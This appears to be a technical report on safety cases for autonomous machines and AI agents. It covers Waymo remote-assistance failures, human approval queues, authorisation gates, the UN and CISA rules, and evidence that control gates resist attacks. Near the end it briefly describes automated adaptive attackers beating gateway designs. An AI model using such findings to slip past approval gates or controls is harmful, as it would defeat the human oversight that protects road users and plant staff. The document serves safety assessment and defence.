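South recommends letting routine, low-risk actions through automatically and asking for explicit human approval when a request is anomalous. For example, the reservoir agent might ask to release more water than its policy allows because heavy rain is on the way. The duty operator may know that a canoe club is using the channel downstream, which no sensor reading or policy shows. There are probably several minutes to spare, and a named person will have to answer for the decision.

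People can also deal with events that nobody wrote a rule for. After a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The student reported minor injuries.

However, an approval adds little if the approver relies on the same information as the agent. If the reservoir's gauge sticks at 2.3 metres, the agent and the operator will both rely on that reading. The technician in the self-driving laboratory was a better check because they could look at the vials. The nearest equivalent for a remote approver is a second gauge or a camera, shown alongside the exact command rather than the agent's summary of it.

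### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

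There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so the car's first response was better than that of most drivers there. The car had reached a safe state by itself and left it because of the human's answer.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the worker answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an old picture. The lack of a US licence seems an unlikely explanation, since Waymo allows only overseas staff to hold just a foreign one. The median delay from Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds each way. That is short compared with the time children take to board a bus, but individual delays can be much longer than the median.

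The wording of the question may also have mattered. It combined two facts, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking only whether the stop arms were out, and accepting "can't tell" as an answer, would make errors less likely.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the vehicle can detect the danger itself. For example, if a remote worker approves a route through a parked lorry, the car's sensors will show that the route is blocked. In Austin, however, the car had sent the remote worker a query about the fact it needed in order to recognise the advice as dangerous.

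The car could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a car is 95 per cent sure that a bus has its signals on, and that remote staff are wrong 2 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

Even if staff are right 98 per cent of the time, a car that always obeyed them would still pass a loading bus in more than a quarter of the cases where they answered "No". If a second worker independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall below 1 per cent. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because both workers might be looking at the same blurred picture.

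A wrong "Yes" delays the car briefly, but a wrong "No" could kill a child. The safety case should therefore require more evidence for an approval that sets a stationary machine moving than for one that keeps it still. A car stopped for a school bus, for example, could wait until its own cameras showed the stop arms folding in.

Waymo had already changed its software to deal with school buses. A month before the Austin event, it reported to the US road-safety regulator that cars stopped for a bus would sometimes set off again before the bus's signals ended (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Fixing the car's judgement might not help if a remote worker can overrule it, so the safety case needs to cover both the car's decisions and the remote worker's. The NTSB is also investigating a later event in Austin, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's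 *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

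According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo apologised at a city hearing. It said the surge in requests that had left cars waiting had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, which held up those trying to get a stopped car moved.

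A stopped car can also trap others. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

### How a queue stops a fleet

A small model with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. A fleet has N = 600 cars. While moving, each car asks for help once every T minutes on average, then stops until it gets an answer. Each of the c = 15 remote workers takes s = 0.5 minutes per answer, so together they can give c/s = 30 answers a minute.

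On a normal day each car asks about once an hour, so the staff receive roughly 10 requests a minute and are busy a third of the time. In a power cut each car asks every 10 minutes, and demand jumps to 60 requests a minute. Demand exceeds capacity when

N/T > c/s

which for this fleet means whenever the cars ask more often than about once every 20 minutes. A backlog then grows, but not without limit, because a car that is waiting does not ask anything else. The backlog levels off when the cars still moving produce exactly as many requests as the staff can answer. At that point the number of stopped cars n and the average time W that each one waits are

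n = N − cT/s and W = Ns/c − T

| | Requests a minute at first | Answers a minute possible | Cars stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 30 | about 5 | 30 seconds |
| Power cut | 60 | 30 | 300 | 10 minutes |
| Power cut, answers take a minute | 60 | 15 | 450 | 30 minutes |

In the second row, half the fleet is standing still, and about 190 cars have stopped within ten minutes of the lights going out. The third row doubles the answer time, because a dark, crowded junction may take longer to judge, and this triples the wait.

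Doubling the staff to 30 would only just meet the demand in the second row, and requests that arrived in bunches would still queue. Halving the number of requests from the cars would have about the same effect and would probably be much cheaper. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help and how long each request takes to answer. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, so nobody outside the companies can do the calculation for a real fleet.

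The model also assumes that every car waits for its answer. According to the summary of Waymo's letter in Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, the company's cars resolve most requests before a person responds. This would shorten the queue considerably, but it makes late answers a hazard. A "Yes, go" that was right for one junction might reach the car at the next, so each answer should expire once its request is resolved. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands.

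### What Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The queue model supports this view, since every car in it behaves as designed and the fleet still stops. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University thought the event showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

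During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began telling the cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and further training for first responders. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, when the fleet was smaller.

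Fewer checks would shorten the queue, but the safety case would then have to rely more on the car's judgement. The 7,000 crossings would be good evidence of how reliable that judgement is if Waymo had reported how many involved human help and how many led to a near miss.

Another remedy is a time limit on each request. If nobody answers a request from an Aurora truck, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Stopping on the hard shoulder is reasonable for one truck, but if a network failure sent 50 trucks there within a few minutes, they might not all find room and could block the route an ambulance needs. The hazard analysis for a time limit should therefore include the case where requests from the whole fleet time out at once.

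### Approvers who stop looking

Even a team that keeps up with its approval requests may stop reading them properly. South gives the example of an agent that manages an advertising budget and makes hundreds of changes within seconds. A person who had to approve each change would soon do so by reflex. An operating envelope can reduce the load by limiting human approval to the exceptions.

Suppose an operator is asked to approve 200 valve movements a shift, of which 1 in 1,000 is hazardous. The operator would see a hazardous request about once every five shifts, after nearly a thousand harmless ones. If the gate's rules decided 90% of the requests, the operator would see only 20 a shift and could check each more carefully. But the rules might wrongly approve some hazardous requests, which the operator would then never see.

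Let a₀ be the share of hazardous requests that operators catch when they see everything, a₁ the share they catch among the few that reach them under the new arrangement, and x the share that the rules wrongly approve. The rules improve safety if

(1 − x)a₁ > a₀

Suppose that operators who received fewer requests caught 90 per cent of the hazardous ones they saw, instead of 60 per cent. The arrangement would then be safer as long as the rules wrongly approved fewer than a third of all hazardous requests. These percentages are invented too, but a company can measure its own by mixing in test requests with known correct answers.

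The companies mostly describe working conditions instead. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row. They leave their desks for breaks, may not use personal devices in the workspace and can report fatigue without penalty. May Mobility's staff answer questions before each shift about whether they are rested and sober. These precautions are sensible, and more necessary on a 12-hour night shift, but they do not measure how often a tired person gives a wrong answer. When Markey asked Aurora for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, Interiano replied that the staff only give advice, and listed no events.

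### Police officers have no password

A police officer directing traffic has legal authority over a driver but no credential that a machine can check. Road workers who close a lane with cones are in a similar position. In November 2026, Waymo's difficulties with both led California to bar its driverless cars from freeways.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which highway patrol cars hold back all traffic so that a crew can clear debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how the car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated, then rejoined the line after officers closed the gap. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) declared Waymo's driverless freeway operations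 an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Sataua (2026) in the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but continued freeway testing with specialists at the wheel. To get the restriction lifted, it has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

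This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. It had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, updated the software and resumed in late July. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars had driven into construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo issued another recall on 20 November, which covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic.

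An authorisation gate can't help if the machine doesn't recognise that someone is giving it an order. When a patrol car weaves slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, a self-driving car's software may treat it as slow traffic with a gap beside it. The safety case therefore needs to claim that the machine can recognise when someone is directing it and what they want.

The opposite error is to obey someone with no authority. Hogan asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. A uniform is a weak credential because anyone can buy one, and many people who direct traffic after a crash don't wear one. As with emergency stops, a designer could have the car stop for anyone who signals it to, wherever stopping is safe, but require stronger evidence before it obeys a signal to break a traffic rule. The car should keep checking for collisions in either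 case, because an officer who waves it forward may not have seen a cyclist.

A remote worker could judge whether the person in the road looks like an officer, but may not have time. At 65 miles per hour a car covers 290 metres in ten seconds, and stopping in a freeway lane to wait for an answer is dangerous. On a city street the car can wait, but a power cut that puts officers at many junctions would also create a long queue of requests for remote workers.

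Waymo says its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from those miles. The figure also covers only injury-causing crashes, and neither November incident involved a crash. A fleet with a very good average record can still be dangerous to road crews standing in a lane they believe is closed.

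Authorities can send some orders through a channel that a company can authenticate. California's new rules let emergency officials send an electronic request that a fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. That would suit a large fire or a planned closure, but an officer who steps into a junction to stop a car has only a few seconds and can signal only by hand.

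## What standards and law require

An assessor can demand evidence only where a law, a contract or a standard the owner has adopted gives them the right. Many countries are about to require safety cases by law for driverless road vehicles. Owners of industrial plant have new official advice on AI and on access to their equipment, but it is voluntary.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems, which do all the steering, braking and accelerating under stated conditions. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the texts differ mainly in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation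 No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which must each turn it into national law before it becomes binding.

Regulation 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of it on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect on the same day, so it cannot apply before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the rules would enter into force in roughly one month. That may be right for the technical regulation, but it is too early for Regulation 185.

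Until then, an assessor has to work with older rules or none. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles, and its current version dates from 24 March 2026. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In January, the US road-safety regulator asked the public whether the draft global technical regulation would conflict with existing US standards or hold back innovation (NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). A country that decides it cannot adopt the regulation has to tell the UN forum why.

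Both UN texts require the manufacturer to document a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The evidence comes from simulation and from tests on tracks and public roads. An approval authority reviews the case under Regulation 185. Under the technical regulation, who reviews it depends on the country, and in Canada manufacturers certify their own compliance.

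The comparison with a human driver needs care where authorisation is concerned, because no intruder can take over thousands of human drivers at once. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that careful people driving a fleet's routes would cause 100 injury crashes a year, and that the automated fleet causes 40. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an intruder sending false commands that cause 2,000 more. The expected total is

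40 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 60 crashes a year

so the fleet does better than the human drivers on average. In most years it would record only the 40. A manufacturer that relied on average crash rates could meet the human benchmark without examining the intruder at all. The separate duty to show no unreasonable risk gives an assessor a better reason to ask about it.

The clearest rule on authorisation, as Sandhu and colleagues report it, is that vehicles must support remote termination and prevent reactivation until somebody restores authorisation. This agrees with the general principle that a missing credential should block a restart. Remote termination is also a powerful command, so the safety case should explain who may send it, how many vehicles one message can reach and what a vehicle does if it receives the message in a tunnel.

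Restoring authorisation also needs thought. If 15 people have to check 3,000 stopped vehicles individually and each check takes two minutes, the last vehicle waits

3,000 × 2/15 = 400 minutes

or nearly seven hours. One message that released the whole fleet would be much faster, but it would also restart the few vehicles that had stopped for a good reason, and a thief who stole that credential could do the same.

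The rules assume that the driving software does not keep learning and changing its behaviour on the road. This removes one way an agent can change while its name and keys stay the same. Manufacturer updates are another, which UN Regulation No. 156 covers separately.

Once vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, unauthorised modifications and cybersecurity incidents, all of which go to the authority through the same channel.

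### Remote operators are mostly undefined

The UN texts deal only loosely with remote staff, who have already sent one driverless car past a loading school bus and left others waiting at dark junctions. The draft of Regulation 185 refers to "remote" functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Under the proposal, the UN working party would distinguish remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote intervention, and specify which of these the regulation covers.

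The expert group that wrote the rules had not agreed on definitions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed note under which "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" would mean the same thing. Both terms would cover cases where the system needs help with a tactical decision, such as how to get round an obstacle, but still does all the driving.

On that reading, the worker who told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals was performing a remote intervention. A Tesla employee who steers a car over a network would not be performing one, because the car is no longer doing all the driving. The employee's commands control the wheels more directly than the Waymo worker's answer did, so an assessor who searched the safety case only for "remote intervention" could miss the permission to steer remotely, which is the more dangerous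 of the two.

France has gone further in specifying who may carry out remote interventions. DGITM (2024), a French government transport directorate, describes an August 2022 decree that defines two roles. An operator carries out the interventions according to the system's procedures, and a supervisor checks that the procedures are followed. French rules also require an authorised person with a driving licence for the category of vehicle involved. An assessor can easily check a licence, but it shows only that its holder can drive from inside a vehicle. A separate test would be needed to show that the person can judge a junction from a delayed video image.

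According to the same directorate, the EU's 2022 regulation contains some definitions and safety requirements for remote intervention, which give an assessor in the EU a starting point. The UN may take years to address the matter. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the expert group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the original texts did not address, and it plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

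A manufacturer can list every message a remote person can send, and state how the vehicle responds to each, without waiting for the definitions. An assessor could then test the list, whatever the regulation eventually calls the remote person's job.

### Vehicle cybersecurity rules

UN Regulation No. 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity and the management system a manufacturer uses to maintain it. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, says the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's standard on the same subject. A manufacturer that has followed the standard should therefore have much of the material an authority will ask for.

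The two UN regulations cover slightly different vehicles. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, includes trailers that have at least one electronic control unit. Regulation 185, on automated driving, covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but has no category for trailers. When a driverless lorry pulls a trailer with electronic brakes, both vehicles therefore fall under the cybersecurity rules, but only the lorry falls under the automated-driving rules. The lorry's safety case should still cover the trailer, because a false brake command to the trailer could make the whole vehicle jack-knife.

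In April 2026 the UN task force on cybersecurity considered amendments to Regulation 155 for vehicles that several companies build in stages, and discussed the remote operation of automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). When one company makes the chassis and another adds the driving computer, somebody has to take responsibility for the keys they both use.

A cybersecurity rule can make it harder for an intruder to send a command, but it may not establish what the command could do. PAS 11281, a British code of practice from 2018, addresses this gap. Adelard, the consultancy that wrote it, says in *Road ecosystems* that the government commissioned the code to help companies keep security risks from becoming unacceptable safety risks. The code mostly describes outcomes and leaves companies to choose how to achieve them. Adelard also says it can help manufacturers interpret and apply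 the UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates.

Bloomfield and colleagues, who work at Adelard, list four parts of a safety analysis that security may change. A driverless bus can illustrate each of them:

- The boundary of the system. A safety team might have stopped at the bumpers, but the remote-assistance centre can also affect where the bus goes.
- The systems that can affect safety. The ticket machine becomes one of them if it shares a network with the brakes.
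- The people involved. The analysis now has to consider a thief and a careless contractor as well as passengers and other road users.
- The assumptions behind the design. The team may have assumed that a speed reading is either correct or obviously broken, but an attacker can send one that is wrong and plausible.

For one of the seven steps in the code's risk assessment, Bloomfield and colleagues used a security-informed Hazop. In a Hazop, a team takes each flow of data and asks what would happen if it deviated in various ways, for example if a target speed were missing, too high or too late. The causes in an ordinary Hazop are faults and mistakes, but the security-informed version also includes malicious acts and needs security specialists on the team.

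Their study of an experimental self-driving vehicle shows how this can help. The team found that either a hardware fault or an attack could leave the vehicle without a usable camera picture. They recommended checking that the picture was still arriving and usable, which would help in both cases. But losing the advanced cruise control triggered an emergency stop, and the team counted stopping too often as a hazard in itself, whereas a security engineer working alone might have considered every emergency stop a success.

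Bloomfield and colleagues expect PAS 11281 to be challenging for industry, and suggest applying only part of it where a project lacks defined processes or enough information. They also recommend repeating the hazard analysis periodically, and whenever a safety-related component or the known threat changes. An assessor who is told that a company follows the code should therefore ask which parts it left out and when it last repeated the analysis.

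### When to write the safety case

The order of work that a standard suggests can affect the quality of a safety case. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) discuss two standards that seem to conflict on when to develop the safety case. A reader of ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, could conclude that the safety case should be finished just before release. A reader of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, could see it as the foundation on which to build the product. Loba and colleagues acknowledge that ISO 26262 does allow a team to revise its earlier work.

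The order of claims and evidence matters because a team that gathers evidence first tends to build its argument around whatever it has. For example, a team with 50,000 test results showing that its authorisation gate rejects forged commands may write a safety case that barely covers what happens when the gate rejects a genuine command to brake. If the team had written the claims first, it would have noticed the missing evidence while it could still change the design.

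Loba and colleagues favour an older scheme in which the safety case develops in three stages. A preliminary version follows the requirements review, an interim version follows the first design, and an operational version with complete evidence comes before the product enters service. Giving an interlock its own credential costs very little at the preliminary stage, but doing so after release may mean recalling every vehicle.

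They also argue that collecting the documents that standards call for is no longer enough to make an adequate case for an automated vehicle. Someone has to explain how the documents together show that the vehicle is safe. They expect a coherent argument to reduce a manufacturer's legal risk after an accident, since a court may re-examine the reasoning. A badly reasoned case could presumably increase that risk, because it would record what the company had overlooked.

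ISO/PAS 8800 guides companies in building a structured safety argument for an AI system in a road vehicle and maintaining it throughout the system's life. This approach should suit a model that its supplier keeps updating.

### Official principles for AI in industrial plant

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies issued voluntary principles for AI in operational technology (OT). The principles explicitly cover AI agents and do not override existing law. Their strongest statement about safety is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because such models may be too unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

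How much this rules out depends on what counts as a safety decision. The reservoir agent described earlier makes an operating decision when it moves a valve from 35 to 40 per cent while independent limits protect the pipe and the water level, but it makes a safety decision when it decides that a low-level alarm is false and carries on. It could do both within a minute, so the owner would have to set its permissions separately for each command. The safety case also has to show that the independent limits are sufficient, because without them moving the valve becomes a safety decision too.

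The principles also describe where each kind of AI usually belongs. They use the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's computers in levels, from the sensors and motors at level 0 up to the business network at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. An agent that opens valves does not fit this arrangement, because it reasons like a language model but controls equipment at level 0.

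The agencies also prefer network designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent route back in. That works well for software that predicts when a pump will wear out, but an agent that controls the pump needs some inbound route. An owner who wants such an agent is therefore departing from the preferred design and should justify this in the safety case. The inbound route is also the natural place for an authorisation gate, provided the agent has no other way in.

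Where AI actively controls a system, the agencies advise owners to limit what it does without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. An assessor should therefore ask how human approval works in practice. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from ordinary machines and users.

The advice on fallback is that an owner should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI, and that there should be a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. The plant's existing safety and emergency procedures should also cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass it.

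This advice is sound, but manual fallback works only if someone can still operate the plant manually. The agencies warn that staff may lose those skills if they rely heavily on AI. Suppose a plant falls back to manual control twice a year and has ten operators who are equally likely to be on shift. Each would handle a real fallback about once in five years. The safety case would therefore need evidence from regular drills, because real fallbacks would be too rare to keep operators in practice.

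Contracts can make parts of the advice enforceable. The agencies suggest that owners require suppliers to explain what AI their products contain and where the models run. Suppliers should also disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and the owner should control when AI features are on. An assessor may have no legal right to see a supplier's test results, but the owner can obtain that right by writing it into the purchase order.

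The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are written mostly for office and data systems, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that plants need. An owner can follow every principle and still have no accepted benchmark for how reliable an agent should be.

### The US guide to zero trust in plants

Under zero trust, a security system does not automatically trust users or devices inside a network, and keeps checking each one. In April 2026, CISA and four other US government departments and agencies published a guide to applying zero trust in operational technology (OT). The guide does not discuss AI agents, and uses the word "agent" to mean monitoring software on a computer.

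Much of it is still useful for controlling them. It recommends dividing a plant's network finely enough to separate the control systems from the safety systems, a boundary the Triton attackers crossed. It also suggests setting permissions to read or write individual data points inside a controller. With these, the reservoir agent could write the position of valve 3 but only read the low-level alarm setting. The gate would still have to enforce the limits on level and pressure.

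Each part of the divided network should be able to keep its critical functions running without outside help. A plant that relies on a distant authorisation server would therefore need a local copy of that server or cached permissions.

The guide describes emergency access as "non-negotiable" and calls for documented procedures and, where necessary, time-limited override accounts with strict auditing. It generally recommends digital signatures over full encryption for messages in the plant. A controller cannot act on an encrypted command that it cannot decrypt, but it can still read a signed command after the certificate expires, so operations can continue.

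That works only if the gate accepts at least some commands with an expired certificate. If it rejects them all, signing halts the plant just as encryption would.

Some of the guide's allowances for old equipment would be a poor fit for an AI agent. For example, it allows operators in some plants to share a privileged account, with physical controls and good procedures to compensate. An owner could let people share an account and still give every agent its own account.

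The guide says that shutting down a plant after its safety network is compromised can limit the damage to financial loss. This is right for a process that is safe when it stops, but a reactor that still needs cooling after shutdown requires a more detailed plan. The guide does tell security teams to work with the people who run the equipment to determine the effects of isolating it.

The guide's most useful link between access and safety is management of change, a procedure that plants already have. Engineers, safety staff, operators and maintenance staff review any proposed change to the equipment before it is made. The guide applies this procedure to access rules too. Shortening a login session from eight hours to 15 minutes would then need a safety review, because an operator might have to log in again during an emergency.

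### What each text asks for

The table compares the texts' requirements regardless of their legal force. Only the UN regulations are written as binding law, and one of those is still a draft.

| Text | Safety case | Access control | Link between access and safety | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Required | Cybersecurity measures, and authorisation before a remotely terminated vehicle restarts | Security incidents count as reportable safety events | Cover driving systems, and assume no learning on the road |
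| UN Regulation 155, with ISO/SAE 21434 | Not the main subject; deals with cybersecurity management | Part of vehicle cybersecurity | PAS 11281 can help to make it | Automated driving brings some light vehicles into scope |
| PAS 11281 | Helps to build one | Suggests features of adequate security | Its main purpose | Written in 2018, before they were common |
| IEC 62443-3-3 | Not the main subject; deals with security | Detailed requirements | Security should not disable essential functions | Written in 2013, before they were common |
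| Principles for AI in OT, December 2025 | Not required, but AI failures should go into safety procedures | Recommended, with a separate identity for the AI in logs | Human oversight and fallback to non-AI control | Covered explicitly |
| Zero trust guide for OT, April 2026 | Not required | Its main subject | Emergency access, and a safety review of changes to access | Not discussed |

An assessor of factory equipment should also consult the current versions of several texts that are not in the table, including IEC 61508, IEC TS 63069 on combining safety and security, ISO 10218:2025 for robots, and the EU's Machinery Regulation and Cyber Resilience Act.

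The only texts in the table that make a safety case compulsory are about road vehicles, and the one that deals most directly with AI agents is voluntary. The two US-led guides complement each other. The December principles cover agents but give fairly little detail on granting and withdrawing their permissions, while the April guide covers permissions but has fairly little on agents. An owner who wants to give an agent control of a valve could reasonably write both guides into the plant's rules, and an assessor could then hold the owner to them.

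### Are separate assessments enough?

Companies often have one team show that a machine meets its safety standards and another show that it meets its security standards. People disagree about whether the two results together are enough.

Keeping safety and security assessments separate has practical advantages. Few people can judge both a braking calculation and a key-exchange protocol, and an assessor who attempts both may do one badly. Separate certificates also show who is responsible for what. The timescales also differ, because a security team may have to fix a newly discovered flaw within days, while a safety review takes weeks.

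Suppose a machine receives 24 security updates a year and a full safety review takes three weeks. Reviewing every update would take 72 weeks of work a year, so a single safety team could not keep up. The company would have to postpone security fixes or skip reviews, and either could leave the machine more dangerous than separate assessments would.

Bloomfield and colleagues disagree, arguing that safety and security are too closely connected to treat separately. They note that vehicle standards have not treated the two in an integrated way. They work for the consultancy that wrote PAS 11281, so they have an interest in companies adopting joint assessment. Loba and colleagues offer some support with a different argument, that a collection of documents from various standards does not amount to a sound safety case.

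Two correct assessments can still leave a system unsafe. Suppose a chemical plant's safety file assumes that an operator can open a drain valve from the control room within two minutes of an alarm, while its security file requires a code from the operator's phone for every login. Phones are banned from the control room because flammable gas may be present, so the operator has to fetch one from a locker, which takes seven minutes. The safety assessor approves the two-minute assumption because the valve opens in ten seconds, and the security assessor approves the login because nobody can get in without a code.

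Separate assessments can catch this problem without a joint standard if the phone codes are already in use on the day of the assessment. The two-minute assumption was in the file, and a competent safety assessor would have tested it by timing a real operator, including the login. But if the security team introduces the codes six months later, following its own procedure and complying fully with its own standard, the safety assessment is already over and its two-minute test is out of date.

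The weakness therefore comes mainly from assumptions that one team relies on and the other can change. A company could keep its separate specialists and certificates but maintain a joint list of these assumptions. For the chemical plant, the list would include the two-minute limit, who may alter the interlock and how long a permission works without a network. Both teams would have to approve any change that affected an item on the list, much as the April guide proposes for changes to access rules. If only one in six of the 24 updates affected a listed assumption, the safety reviews would take 12 weeks a year instead of 72.

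The list will be incomplete, because people tend to leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to write down. A security-informed Hazop is a good way to find more of them, and is probably worth doing at least once for any machine that can seriously hurt someone. After that, the two teams need a rule for deciding which updates to examine together. The rule should include updates to an AI agent's model, even if the supplier describes them as security fixes.

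## Evidence for the claim, and keeping it true in service

Whichever team examines an update needs to know what evidence the safety case relied on and whether the update has invalidated it. Six kinds of evidence can support the claim that only permitted commands reach a machine's actuators. The table ranks them, strongest first, by how much each should persuade an assessor who doubts the claim.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
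|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal proof | The gate's logic rejects every command outside the permission, including ones nobody has thought of. | Whether the installed software matches the proved model, and whether the proof's assumptions hold on site. |
| 2. Adaptive attack | Attackers who saw the gate's responses and adjusted their next attempt did not get through. | Attackers with more time, better tools or a route around the gate. |
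| 3. Penetration test | Hired testers could not reach the actuators of the real installation in the time they had. | Anything they lacked the time or permission to try, and anything that has changed since. |
| 4. Fixed attack suite | The gate rejects a list of known attacks, and engineers can repeat the test after every update. | Attacks that are not on the list. |
| 5. Operating record | How often the gate refuses legitimate commands in real use, and which incidents staff noticed. | Whether anyone attacked, and whether an attack passed for a fault. |
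| 6. Design review | The plans put the right checks in the right places. | Whether anyone built the checks and switched them on. |

A safety case that relied only on the top row would have missed most of the real failures described earlier. The attacker in Poland used default passwords, which a proof about a gate would never reveal but a penetration tester would probably try early, so the case needs both proof and penetration testing. A design review is the weakest evidence, but it is cheap and can be done while the design can still be changed.

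The excavator study shows why adaptive attacks rank above a fixed list. Heydari Shahna and colleagues built one version of their gateway without the check on a permission's scope. This version blocked 95 per cent of the 504 fixed attacks that could have succeeded, letting 24 through. Their automated attackers then beat it in all 16 campaigns, even when each campaign was limited to 64 attempts. The attackers beat eleven other designs just as reliably. Only the full method and a stricter variant withstood them.

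### How much zero successes can prove

Suppose each attack has a chance p of getting past the gate, and the attacks are independent. The chance that n attacks in a row all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The hospital robot's gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions in its live trials, so the bound is 3/109, or about 2.8 per cent. A claim that fewer than 1 attack in 10,000 succeeds would need 30,000 trials without a single success.

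Independence is hard to establish because Chepuri and Srivastava repeated similar attacks many times. The 109 actions fell into five kinds of deviation. If each kind is one attack repeated, n is 5 and the exact formula gives a bound of 45 per cent. The right figure lies between 2.8 and 45 per cent. Neither model tried to use a tool that the mission had not granted, so n is zero for that kind of deviation and the live trials give no bound.

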